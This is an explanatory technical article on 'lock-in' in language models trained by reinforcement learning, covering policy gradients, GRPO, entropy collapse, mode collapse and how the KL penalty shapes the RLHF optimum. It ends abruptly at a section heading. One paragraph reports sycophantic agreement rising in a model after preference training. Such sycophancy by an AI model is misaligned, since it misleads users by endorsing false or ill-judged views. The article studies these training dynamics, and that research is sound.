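# Reasoning lock-in in language models trained by reinforcement learning: exploration failure, local optima and how to detect them

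## What does it mean for a trained model to be locked in?

Reinforcement learning makes a language model more likely to repeat whatever earned reward in practice tasks. Sometimes the model becomes locked in, meaning that it keeps to one way of working although it could carry out another that would earn more. In *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to diagnose simulated patients by questioning them, and rewarded only the final diagnosis. The reward rose, but the agent's questions got no better at drawing out new clinical facts. When the researchers replaced every answer from the patients with "Unknown", the agent's score fell from 41.25 to 30.50 before training but only from 61.00 to 55.50 after it, so the trained agent relied less on what the patients said.

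### How developers train a language model

Training starts with pretraining, which adjusts a neural network's weights to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The resulting base model is more likely to continue text than to answer questions. For example, it may follow "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?" (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). All training after pretraining is called post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from example answers to respond in a question-and-answer format.

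Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes next, for qualities that nobody can write down as a rule. People look at two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. From many such choices developers train a reward model, which gives any response a single score $r$. The usual version assumes that the probability of a person preferring response $i$ to response $j$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

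$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}}$$

People therefore prefer a response with a one-point lead about 73% of the time, and one with a three-point lead about 95% of the time.

The model then writes complete responses, called rollouts, to a set of prompts. The reward model scores them, and a weight update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The model's own rollouts are therefore its training data, whereas in supervised fine-tuning someone else supplies the examples. This matters for lock-in because a response that never comes up in a rollout never gets a score.

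A reward model only approximates what people want, and hard optimisation against it can produce responses that score well and are bad. Developers therefore usually subtract a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from a reference model (normally the model as it stood before this stage). Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference. The KL divergence measures how far the two differ as probability distributions, and a larger beta means a stronger pull back. OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, which set the pattern for this recipe, used comparisons on about 33,000 prompts and reinforcement learning on 31,000, by Lambert's account.

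Outcome-based RL replaces the reward model with a check on the result, such as whether the final answer matches the reference or the code passes its tests. Most papers call it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Most recent reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, are trained this way. DeepSeek R1, the model that made RLVR famous, took 147,000 GPU hours of reinforcement learning on top of 2.8 million for pretraining. Lambert puts single experiments in 2026 at 10,000 to 100,000 GPU hours. Several laboratories now train separate specialists with reinforcement learning before they merge the skills into one model.

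Training pipelines often include both preference training and outcome-based RL. The Olmo 3 Think models, documented in *Olmo 3* (2025), go through supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization (DPO, which learns from pairs of responses without a separate reward model), then outcome-based RL. The last stage has no KL penalty, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). So when a model is narrow after "RL", its training may have included human preferences, a KL penalty, both or neither.

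### Policy, strategy and exploration

In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, and these determine the probability of each complete response. This definition does not include strategies, and thousands of different token sequences can solve a problem in the same way, so someone has to decide which differences between responses count as differences in strategy.

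*Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) counts two correct solutions to a mathematics problem as different approaches if they differ in the tools they use (algebra or geometry, say), in how they set the problem up, or in the viewpoint they take. Differences in wording, notation and layout do not count. Two annotators per item, working independently, agreed on 80% of 80 solution pairs, so the distinction is usable but not sharp. For agents whose task is to train another language model, *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines a strategy as a choice of training algorithm, data source and training stages, and treats learning rates, data formats and bug fixes as execution. Other definitions would also be reasonable in both cases, and any claim that a model is locked in depends on which definition is used.

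Exploration means trying alternatives in order to learn what they earn; exploitation means repeating what has already paid. In ordinary language model training, exploration comes from the randomness of sampling and from little else. Policy entropy measures how much of that randomness there is. For a choice among options $a$ with probabilities $\pi(a)$,

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\,\log \pi(a)$$

Suppose a policy solves a problem by either algebra or geometry. If it picks each half the time, the entropy of its choice is 0.693 (using natural logarithms). The entropy falls to 0.325 if it picks algebra 90% of the time, 0.056 at 99%, and zero if it always picks algebra. In a batch of eight rollouts, geometry has a 57% chance of appearing at least once when the split is 90 to 10. At 99 to 1 the chance is below 8%, so most batches contain no information about geometry. An exploration failure occurs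 when the policy tries an alternative too rarely to reveal that it is better.

The entropy in a training log usually measures variation in the next token rather than in strategy. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, define entropy both for whole responses and for the next token at a given point, and they plot the per-token average during training. In a search-agent run described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), next-token entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps and the agent stopped exploring. That is a single run, and token entropy is less closely tied to exploration than it suggests. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) points out that a policy can keep its token entropy high by varying locally plausible tokens that all lead into invalid reasoning. In the outcome-based experiments of *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for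 Large Reasoning Models* (2025), the correlation between entropy and performance depended heavily on the task. Low token entropy is therefore a reason to examine a model more closely, but high token entropy is only weak evidence that the model is still exploring different strategies.

### Local optima and plateaus

If the reward curve flattens below what some other policy would earn, the model may be at a local optimum or on a plateau. At a local optimum, no small change to the policy raises expected reward, although a distant policy would earn more. On a plateau, some small change would help, but each update gains so little that progress nearly stops.

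In the simplest setting, theory suggests that lock-in is a plateau. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves that if the policy has a separate parameter for every option, gradient ascent can reach the best policy under certain conditions, even though the objective is not concave. This may take a very long time. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) revisits a three-option example from *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Training starts with 94% of the probability on the worst option, 5% on the middle one and 1% on the best. Even with exact gradients, which have no sampling noise, the policy first moves to the 0.9 option and needs more than 7,000 iterations to leave it. If the 5% and 1% are swapped, the policy is already close to the best one after 100 iterations.

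All of a language model's behaviour depends on shared weights, not a separate number for each option, so an update that helps on one prompt can hurt on another. Mei and Osband construct an exact case in which shared parameters create a true resting point below the optimum, but for their own modified update rule, not the standard one. These results leave open whether large models get stuck in this stronger sense. Petrenko and colleagues use the common phrase "premature convergence to a local optimum" for outcome-based RL, but a flat stretch at the end of a run is not enough to tell an optimum from a plateau. The difference matters mainly for choosing a remedy, since more training will eventually end a plateau.

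### Three conditions for lock-in

A model is locked in when all of the following hold:

1. Another strategy would earn more under the same reward.
2. The model is able to carry that strategy out.
3. Further training, or evidence that arrives during the task, does not move the model to it.

Lim and colleagues offer a way to put the first condition in numbers. Write $V^\star(s)$ for the best score that strategy $s$ can reach once its execution is as good as possible, $V^\star$ for the best score over all strategies, and $V(\tau)$ for the best score in a run $\tau$ that never leaves its initial strategy $s_1$. Then

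$$V^\star - V(\tau) = \big[V^\star - V^\star(s_1)\big] + \big[V^\star(s_1) - V(\tau)\big]$$

The left bracket is the score lost to the choice of strategy, and the right bracket is the score lost to imperfect execution. Suppose a run scores 60 with a strategy whose ceiling is 65, while another strategy has a ceiling of 85. Better execution can add at most 5 points, and gaining the other 20 requires changing strategy. A locked-in model can therefore keep improving for quite a while, so a rising score does not rule out lock-in. Strategies also need to be compared by their ceilings, not their current scores. A strategy that the model has hardly practised may score 40 at first and look like a mistake, even if it would later overtake the old one.

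The same study tests the second condition directly. Its agents changed strategy in only 2.1% of the transitions between successive training runs. But when a person told an agent to switch strategies midway, the switched run scored up to 17.44 points higher than the agent's own continuation with the same remaining budget. Inability to carry out another strategy therefore does not explain why the agent kept its original one.

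The third condition needs to specify a training budget. A policy that takes 7,000 iterations to leave a poor option is locked in for a developer who can run only 1,000, but merely slow for one who can run 10,000. The theory that Zou and colleagues give for their diagnosis agent likewise sets a lower bound on the number of updates before escape, but leaves escape possible.

The condition also covers two situations. Training lock-in persists across training updates, as with the diagnosis agent, whose questions stayed uninformative while its weights kept changing. In-task lock-in persists within a single task while the weights stay fixed. Lim and colleagues examined in-task lock-in, since their agents, including Claude Code and Codex CLI, were finished products with ten hours to complete a job. Their results don't show which part of the agents' training, if any, produced the habit. Training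 lock-in may well lead to in-task lock-in, and the diagnosis agent did keep more closely to its initial judgement after training, but evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

### Four causes of a narrow model

A narrow model gives nearly the same answer every time or approaches every problem the same way. People tend to notice this narrowness first, but a model can be narrow without being locked in.

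Failed search causes lock-in. The better strategy was rare in the rollouts, so it was seldom rewarded and training had little to reinforce. Petrenko and colleagues describe this pattern in outcome-based RL, where training narrows the policy around solutions that were already likely under the base model and neglects correct ones that were unlikely. This raises accuracy on a single attempt but lowers pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct.

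A training objective can also concentrate probability by design. If two responses earn the same reward, a policy that always gives one of them is exactly as good, by the measure of expected reward, as a policy that alternates. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, make this argument about RLHF, and they give the policy that is optimal once the KL penalty is in place:

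$$\pi^\star(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

When two responses earn equal rewards, the optimal policy keeps the reference model's proportions. When their rewards differ slightly, the split depends on beta. If the reference model splits evenly and one response's reward is higher by 0.1, a beta of 0.1 gives a split of 73 to 27, and a beta of 0.01 gives the higher-reward response nearly all the probability. In the second case, the model's narrow output reflects the optimum itself rather than a failed search. In the same paper, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, asked for a random persona, named the person Astrid more than 10% of the time. That is repetitive, but the rule-based reward in that experiment was the same for every valid name, so there was no higher-reward strategy for the model to miss.

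A model can also behave badly because the reward is wrong. Sycophancy, endorsing a user's view when it is false or ill judged, is the best-known candidate. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that in Olmo 3 7B, sycophantic agreement more than doubled after the DPO stage and persisted through outcome-based RL. Where a training signal favours agreement, a model that agrees is already doing what the signal rewards, so a more thorough search under the same signal would not help.

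Finally, the ability may be missing. A model that never learned coordinate geometry will solve everything by algebra. If a model succeeds when explicitly told to use the other strategy, it has the ability, which suggests failed search instead. Failure is less conclusive, because a badly worded instruction could also cause it.

### When narrow is best

A narrow model is sometimes optimal. Any finite task with a fixed reward has an optimal policy with no randomness, a fact that Petrenko and colleagues mention as trivial before arguing for keeping entropy up during training. Suppose that on a given problem algebra succeeds 80% of the time and geometry 60%. An even split earns 0.7 on average and pure algebra earns 0.8, so training should drive the entropy over strategies to zero. If the success rates were reversed, the pure-algebra policy would still have zero entropy but would earn 0.6 when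 0.8 was available. The policy can be locked in only in the second case, and measuring variety alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

The best strategy may differ from one problem to the next, so a policy can be deterministic on each problem and still use many strategies overall. The best strategy may also change when the task changes. In outcome-based experiments by Petrenko and colleagues, models that had kept more entropy were easier to train later on a new environment. A narrow policy that was optimal on the old task may be worse than some other strategy on the new one. The policy then meets the first condition for lock-in, and the lost variety lowers its reward only from that point.

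We can call a model locked in only if we know that the 0.8 strategy was available. This partly explains why much of the evidence comes from outcome-based RL, where a checker can determine which of two strategies solves more problems. Under RLHF, the reward is a learned approximation of human preferences, so a strategy with a higher score may be no better for the people whose comparisons were used to train the reward model. Results from mathematics, code and agents with checkable goals suggest what to look for in a model trained on human preferences, but they do not show that lock-in occurs in such a model.

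## Why can reinforcement learning settle on a worse strategy when a better one exists?

A policy gradient update strengthens a strategy according to both how much reward it gets and how often the model already uses it. A common, mediocre strategy can therefore grow faster than a rare, better one, at least for a while, even with only three strategies.

### The update for a choice among strategies

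Suppose a policy chooses among a few strategies and keeps a separate adjustable number $\theta_i$ for each. Call it the strategy's score (the usual term is logit, and it has nothing to do with the score from a reward model). The softmax function turns scores into probabilities:

$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{\sum_k e^{\theta_k}}$$

If strategy $i$ earns reward $r_i$, the average reward is $\bar r = \sum_k \pi_k r_k$. Raising $\theta_i$ increases $\pi_i$ at the rate $\pi_i(1-\pi_i)$ and decreases every other $\pi_k$ at the rate $\pi_k\pi_i$. Adding up the effects on the average gives the policy gradient:

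$$\frac{\partial \bar r}{\partial \theta_i} = \pi_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

Each update changes a strategy's score by the learning rate times the strategy's probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the policy's average reward. Suppose a policy mostly uses strategy A, seldom uses C, and almost never uses B, the best of the three. Its average reward is 0.568.

| Strategy | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Score change | Relative change in probability |
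|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.032 | +0.0288 | +0.6% |
| B | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.432 | +0.0043 | −1.9% |
| C | 0.09 | 0.2 | −0.368 | −0.0331 | −5.6% |

B's advantage is more than 13 times A's, but A is 90 times as likely, so A's score rises almost seven times as fast. A strategy gains probability only if its score rises faster than the probability-weighted average of all score changes, which here is 0.0230. B's score rises more slowly than that, so B becomes less likely even though it is the best strategy.

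With exact gradients and a learning rate of 1, B's probability falls to a low of about 0.62% after roughly 100 updates. By then C has shrunk to about 1.3%, and A no longer gains much at C's expense. B then recovers, but it doesn't return to its initial 1% until about update 300 or overtake A until about update 450. Between updates 100 and 300, the average reward rises only from 0.597 to 0.602. Someone watching the reward curve could reasonably conclude that training had finished, though the policy would eventually earn close to 1.0.

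The recovery is slow because B's small probability reduces both the update to its score and the effect of that update on its probability. If only A and B are left, B gains about $0.8\,\pi_B^2(1-\pi_B)^2$ per update. B takes about 135 updates to reach an even split with A from 1%, about 1,270 from 0.1%, and about 12,500 from 0.01%. With exact gradients, the policy is therefore on a plateau rather than at a local optimum, because B's probability keeps rising.

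### What changes when training relies on samples

Nobody can compute the exact average over everything a language model might write, so training estimates it from rollouts. The most common algorithm in outcome-based RL, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares them with one another. Rollout $i$ gets the advantage

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

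where $G$ is the group size. With eight rollouts, the chance that a group contains no B at all is $0.99^8$, or 0.92. At B's lowest point it is 0.95.

A group without B can still make B less likely. Suppose it contains seven rollouts of A and one of C. Each A gets an advantage of +0.38 and the C gets −2.65, so the update shifts probability from both B and C to A, even though the group contains no evidence about how good B is. When a B appears among seven A's, it gets +2.65. Sampling therefore isn't systematically biased against B, but increases in B's probability depend on a few rare, large updates.

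If every rollout in a group receives the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. In the example, 43% of groups consist entirely of A. The problem is worse on a hard question with a right-or-wrong reward that only B can solve. Every rollout is then wrong in 92% of groups, and the model learns nothing from those groups about which approach to take. A group is just as likely to be uninformative on a question the model already answers correctly 99% of the time, but the model has much less left to learn from that question.

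One outcome-based run in *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) may have become stuck in this way. A 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000 and stayed near zero. Its responses had grown until they hit the length limit, and the share with a properly marked final answer fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Nearly every rollout then failed, so in most updates the model had no differences in reward to learn from. Runaway length probably started the decline, and the lack of reward differences would explain why the model didn't recover.

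### What softmax theory proves

The three-strategy example follows a known pattern. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* proves that with exact gradients and a separate score for every option, the remaining loss after $t$ updates is at most proportional to $1/(c^2t)$, where $c$ is the lowest probability the best option ever has. When a policy starts with equal probabilities, the best option's probability rises from the first update instead of dipping, but a pretrained language model starts with very unequal probabilities.

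For three options the paper also shows when the dip ends. In the notation used here, B can't reach a new low once its probability is at least

$$\frac{r_A - r_C}{2\,(r_B - r_A)}$$

times C's. With rewards of 0.6, 0.2 and 1.0 this ratio is one half, which matches the turning point at 0.62% and 1.3%. In the paper's own example, the one that took more than 7,000 iterations to escape, the ratio is 4. So the wait is longest when the second-best strategy is almost as good as the best, which is also when a developer loses least by stopping early.

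Training can be far slower on tasks with many successive decisions. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) constructs decision problems in which the number of exact updates needed is at least the number of states raised to a power that grows exponentially with how far ahead rewards count. This holds even when training starts from a benign policy. These are worst cases, but they show that there is no general guarantee that a plateau will end within a practical number of updates.

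In the simple setting, sampling alone does not trap the policy permanently. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that the sampled softmax update reaches the best option with probability 1 at any constant learning rate, provided that no two options have equal average rewards. The update to a sampled option's score contains the factor $1-\pi_i$, so updates shrink as the policy becomes more certain, and the policy never becomes certain quickly enough to stop sampling alternatives for good. This guarantee may mean little in practice. The paper also simulated a task with four options and noisy rewards, using ten runs of a million steps at each learning rate. All runs converged at learning rates of 1 and 10, but one was still far from the optimum at 100, and three were at 1,000.

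More aggressive updates can leave a policy permanently stuck on a worse option. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, measure aggressiveness by how quickly a policy would commit to option $a$ if it sampled $a$ at every step. The committal rate is the largest power $\alpha$ for which the probability of choosing any other option, $1-\pi_a$, would shrink at least as fast as $1/t^\alpha$, where $t$ is the number of steps. They prove that an algorithm can be certain of reaching the best option only if this rate is at most 1 for every worse option.

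The number 1 comes from adding up the policy's chances of trying an alternative at each future step. If the chance at step $t$ is proportional to $1/t$, the sum is infinite, and the policy will eventually try an alternative. If the chance starts at 10% and halves after every step, the sum is only 0.2, and the policy has about an 81% chance of never trying an alternative again. Plain softmax gradients have a committal rate of exactly 1. The natural policy gradient, which rescales updates to account for how parameter changes affect the policy's probabilities, has an infinite committal rate. It converges much faster when gradients are exact, but when they are estimated from samples, it has a positive probability of settling on any of the worse options.

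Mei and colleagues connect this to PPO, the algorithm behind much of RLHF, because researchers often interpret PPO as an approximation to the natural gradient. GRPO borrows PPO's clipped update. If the connection holds, some training runs will fail by bad luck, and developers will have to try several random seeds. But the proof assumes noise-free rewards and unlimited training, and does not cover clipped updates.

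None of these results applies directly to a neural network, because its strategies share weights and have no separate scores. Sharing weights could help B. If geometry works better on easy problems, the update may make geometry more likely on hard problems where no rollout used it. Sharing could equally help A if A works better on most of the training set. The theorems don't establish which effect is larger.

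The network's output layer still uses a softmax, so possible outputs still compete for probability. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), a paper on preference training, starts from Ren and Sutherland's finding that pushing down an already unlikely response moves probability mainly to the most likely response. It reproduces the effect in a simple classifier that involves no language. Outcome-based RL also pushes down unlikely responses when they fail, so a similar effect is plausible there. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) uses a softmax simulation with three outcomes (success, a fallback answer and an error). Standard policy gradients could get stuck near the fallback or the error when success was initially unlikely. Both results concern simplified models of training, and neither measures how often a full language model gets stuck.

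### When two strategies are equally good

Training on sampled rollouts can also eliminate one of two strategies that earn the same reward. Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, simulated outcome-based RL on a policy with 300 possible responses. Two sets of 20 responses represented two correct ways of reasoning, or modes. Each mode began with about 48% of the probability, and the 260 wrong responses shared the rest. The two modes stayed equally probable under exact gradients, but their probabilities diverged when training used groups of 8, 16 or 32 rollouts, generally more so with smaller groups. This happens because one mode supplies more of the correct rollouts in a batch by chance, gains probability, and is then more likely to supply more of them in the next batch.

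The researchers then ran 900 trials with different group sizes, KL penalties and starting proportions. They counted a mode as under-sampled once a group contained fewer than one example of it on average. Within 1,000 steps, 92.4% of the trials had an under-sampled mode. Only 2.6% of those modes rose back above the threshold in the next 200 updates, and the typical one almost disappeared.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that sampling noise is not needed. Under exact softmax updates, the ratio between the probabilities of two outcomes changes according to

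$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_j} = \pi_i A_i - \pi_j A_j$$

where $A$ is the advantage. If two outcomes have the same positive advantage, the likelier one pulls ahead. This agrees with the simulation by Li and colleagues, since an exactly equal split stays equal and any imbalance grows. But Sinha and colleagues go on to claim that the ratio grows exponentially and collapse is inevitable, which seems too strong for equally good outcomes. As the wrong answers disappear, the average reward approaches the reward for a correct answer, so the advantages shrink and the drift slows. If only equally good outcomes remain, the formula gives no change at all. A KL penalty also pulls against the drift. Finite groups keep adding fresh imbalances, so in practice sampling noise probably does much of the damage.

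Losing one of two equally good strategies isn't yet lock-in. But if a later task favours the lost strategy, the model will try it very rarely at first, so relearning it will take a long time, as the three-strategy example implies.

### Entropy collapse

In many outcome-based runs, most of the policy entropy disappears early in training and the remainder drifts towards zero, a pattern called entropy collapse. Cui and colleagues, in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), trained eleven open models from four families with three reinforcement learning algorithms and no KL penalty. In the first 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual improvement.

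The usual explanation is a feedback loop. The responses that a policy already favours supply most of its correct rollouts. Reinforcing them makes them still more common, and the next batch contains fewer alternatives. Cui and colleagues gave this loop a formula, which *No Free Lunch* (2025) states for whole responses under the natural policy gradient:

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log \pi(y),\, A(y)\big)$$

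Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and the covariance is over responses sampled from the policy. Entropy falls if likely responses tend to have higher advantages than unlikely ones, and rises if the unlikely ones tend to have higher advantages.

In the three-strategy example, the covariance is 0.057, so entropy falls. C contributes +0.080 because it is unlikely and bad, B contributes −0.020 because it is unlikely and good, and A contributes almost nothing. B therefore slows the fall in entropy, but only in batches that contain it. Once C has almost vanished, the covariance turns negative, and entropy has to rise while the policy moves from A to B. A policy that is switching from a poor strategy to a better one may therefore look less certain for a time.

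Cui and colleagues also fitted a simple relation between entropy $H$ and performance $R$ on test problems, which the abstract of their paper gives as

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

with $a$ and $b$ estimated from the runs. At zero entropy performance reaches $b-a$, and at entropy $H$ the improvement still to come is $a(e^H-1)$. If the relation held throughout a run, developers could predict its ceiling from its early stages, and training would stop improving the model once it had used up its entropy. The relation describes runs in which nobody intervened to keep entropy up. It does not establish that the model needed to lose entropy in order to improve, or that lost entropy is what stopped the improvement.

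The covariance formula does not reliably predict step-by-step changes in entropy during real training. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* compared the formula with entropy changes measured in outcome-based runs and found generally weak correlations. The paper suggests this is because the derivation assumes plain gradient descent, whereas practical training uses a different optimiser. The broad idea behind the formula may still be right.

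Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, look at individual tokens instead. They estimate how much the update for each sampled token raises or lowers entropy at that point in the text:

$$\Delta H_t = -\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_t\,(1-\pi)^2\,(\log \pi + H)\big]$$

where $\pi$ is the token's probability. The last bracket is positive when the token is more likely than $e^{-H}$, which is 78% at an entropy of 0.25. Rewarding such a token lowers entropy, and penalising it raises entropy. For a less likely token the effects reverse. Collapse occurs when the updates that lower entropy outweigh those that raise it.

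They tracked the balance while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with GRPO. Entropy started at about 0.25, dropped sharply within 50 steps and soon approached zero. The estimated changes summed to a strongly negative number during those 50 steps and to nearly zero afterwards. The calculation shows when entropy fell and which tokens contributed, but it doesn't explain why the entropy-lowering updates dominate. The feedback loop is still the best available explanation for that. The formula also treats every token's score as independent, although the scores depend on shared weights.

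Details of the algorithm may add to the fall. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) blames three features of GRPO:

- Clipping, which limits how far one batch can change a token's probability, acts unevenly and favours increases.
- The KL penalty pushes probabilities back up when clipping has switched off the reward signal for a failed response.
- Every token in a successful response gets the same positive advantage, whether or not it contributed to the success.

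Neither clipping nor the KL penalty is necessary for entropy to collapse. Xu and colleagues ran a version with a single update per batch, where clipping has no effect, and entropy fell in almost the same way. Entropy also collapsed in the runs by Cui and colleagues, which had no KL penalty. Assigning the same advantage to every token in a response may still be a cause, since all of these GRPO runs did it.

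The same fall in entropy occurred in at least one logged run of an agent that acts over several turns. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes an outcome-based RL run in which a search agent's entropy collapsed at step 30. In Verma's next two versions, entropy exploded instead. The book reports runs on one or a few GPUs, so this case doesn't show how common the pattern is.

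### Could falling entropy simply be learning?

A model that learns to solve a problem should become more certain about it. When the example policy replaces C with A, entropy falls and reward rises, so losing C does no harm. On this view, the relation Cui and colleagues found between entropy and performance is to be expected, because both reflect how much the model has learned. The final plateau may mean only that the model has learned what it can from the data.

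The outcome-based experiments in *Not All Entropy Is Equal* support part of this objection by showing that a model can be competent with near-zero entropy. One method, GTPO, drove training entropy close to zero early on, but the resulting models solved 61.0% of MATH500 problems at 3 billion parameters and 71.0% at 7 billion. Across the methods compared, keeping more entropy did not reliably improve accuracy.

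But those two figures measure greedy accuracy, where the model always outputs its most likely next token, so lost alternatives matter least on this test. The best 7-billion-parameter model on the same test, trained with a method called DAPO, reached 77.2%, so GTPO's model hadn't reached the highest achievable accuracy either, though we can't tell from this comparison whether low entropy was the reason. When each model had 64 attempts per problem, DAPO's model solved 92.6% of the problems, while two others solved 94.8% and 94.0%. Evidently, some of the solutions that a model no longer samples are still useful.

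The objection holds for most of the lost entropy, but may not hold for the small part that comes from B, the better strategy. In the three-strategy example, entropy over strategies falls from 0.36 to 0.11 in the first 100 updates. Nearly all of that fall comes from dropping C and settling on A, which improves the policy. B's own term accounts for only about 6% of it. An entropy curve would therefore look almost the same if B had never existed and the policy had nothing better than A to find.

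## What do human preferences and the KL penalty add?

Even if training works perfectly, RLHF can make a policy give one answer almost every time when people only slightly prefer that answer. The policy that best balances a reward learned from human preferences against the KL penalty may itself be narrow. In the three-strategy example, by contrast, the better strategy stayed rare because training was slow to reinforce it.

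### The optimal policy

Written out in full for a prompt $x$, the optimal policy under a KL penalty is

$$\pi^\star(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short, and Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, include a version of it. Dividing the objective by beta and rearranging gives

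$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \log Z(x) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^\star)$$

$Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the maximum is at $\pi^\star$.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, X and Y, and 60% of people prefer X. Under the Bradley-Terry model (the formula that turns score differences into preference probabilities), X's reward must exceed Y's by $\ln(0.6/0.4) = \ln 1.5$, or about 0.405. If the reference model gives each answer half the time and beta is 0.1, then

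$$\frac{\pi^\star(X)}{\pi^\star(Y)} = e^{0.405/0.1} = 1.5^{10} \approx 57.7$$

The optimal policy therefore gives X 98.3% of the time. The calculation uses the exact rewards and the exact optimum, so this result does not depend on search.

The optimum strongly favors X because the penalty is small compared with the gain in reward. Moving from an even split to always answering X raises the expected reward by 0.203. The KL divergence between those two policies is $\ln 2$, or 0.693, so the penalty rises by only 0.069. The optimal probability of X stays below 100% because keeping a little probability on Y lowers the penalty slightly more than it lowers the expected reward.

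With an even reference, the policy's odds are the odds of people's preference raised to the power $1/\beta$:

| People who prefer X | Policy at beta = 1 | Policy at beta = 0.1 | Policy at beta = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 59.9% | 98.2% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove this rule for two answers and any reference model. If a share $p$ of people prefers an answer, the answer's optimal probability is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,p^{1/\beta}$. They say $\beta$ is usually between 0.01 and 0.1 in both RLHF and DPO, so the last two columns of the table show the ends of the usual range.

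These values of beta assume rewards on the Bradley-Terry scale. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving beta, so an overconfident reward model makes the policy even narrower. Training a second time on the same preferences, with the first result as the new reference, also narrows the policy because it multiplies the odds again. Two rounds at a beta of 0.1 have the same optimum as one round at 0.05, where the policy gives X 99.97% of the time.

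### Is the narrowing a mistake?

That depends on why people disagreed. If 60% of them have one taste and 40% have another, the policy ignores a large minority. If X is better and 40% of the raters misjudged it, the policy has recovered the right answer from noisy ratings, much as a majority vote would. The Bradley-Terry reward gap is the same in both cases. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that raters disagreed 37% of the time in their own training data, and that this was probably due in large part to chance.

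They also expect RLHF to remove variety that nobody objects to, such as the choice between two synonyms. How much it removes depends on beta more than they suggest. A 51% preference becomes about 60% at a beta of 0.1, but 98% at 0.01.

There is some disagreement about whether to blame the KL penalty. Slocum and colleagues attribute the lost diversity to it. Lanchantin and colleagues and Sinha and colleagues instead attribute the loss to reward maximisation, which the penalty only counteracts. The second view seems closer to the mathematics, since without any penalty the optimal policy would always give X even if only 51% of people preferred it. But Slocum and colleagues do identify a real limitation, which is that the penalty combines two different things:

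$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = -H(\pi) - \sum_y \pi(y)\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

The first term favours a varied policy, and the second favours answers that are likely under the reference model. Beta scales both, so raising it to preserve variety also keeps the model closer to a reference that is worse at what people want. For this reason, Lanchantin and colleagues say that developers cannot raise beta freely.

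Slocum and colleagues trained models on preferences with a separate coefficient for each term of the KL penalty. These models gave more varied answers than DPO models and were more accurate on difficult mathematics problems when allowed several attempts. This suggests that at least some of the variety that ordinary preference training removes helps models solve problems.

### When the reference model is already lopsided

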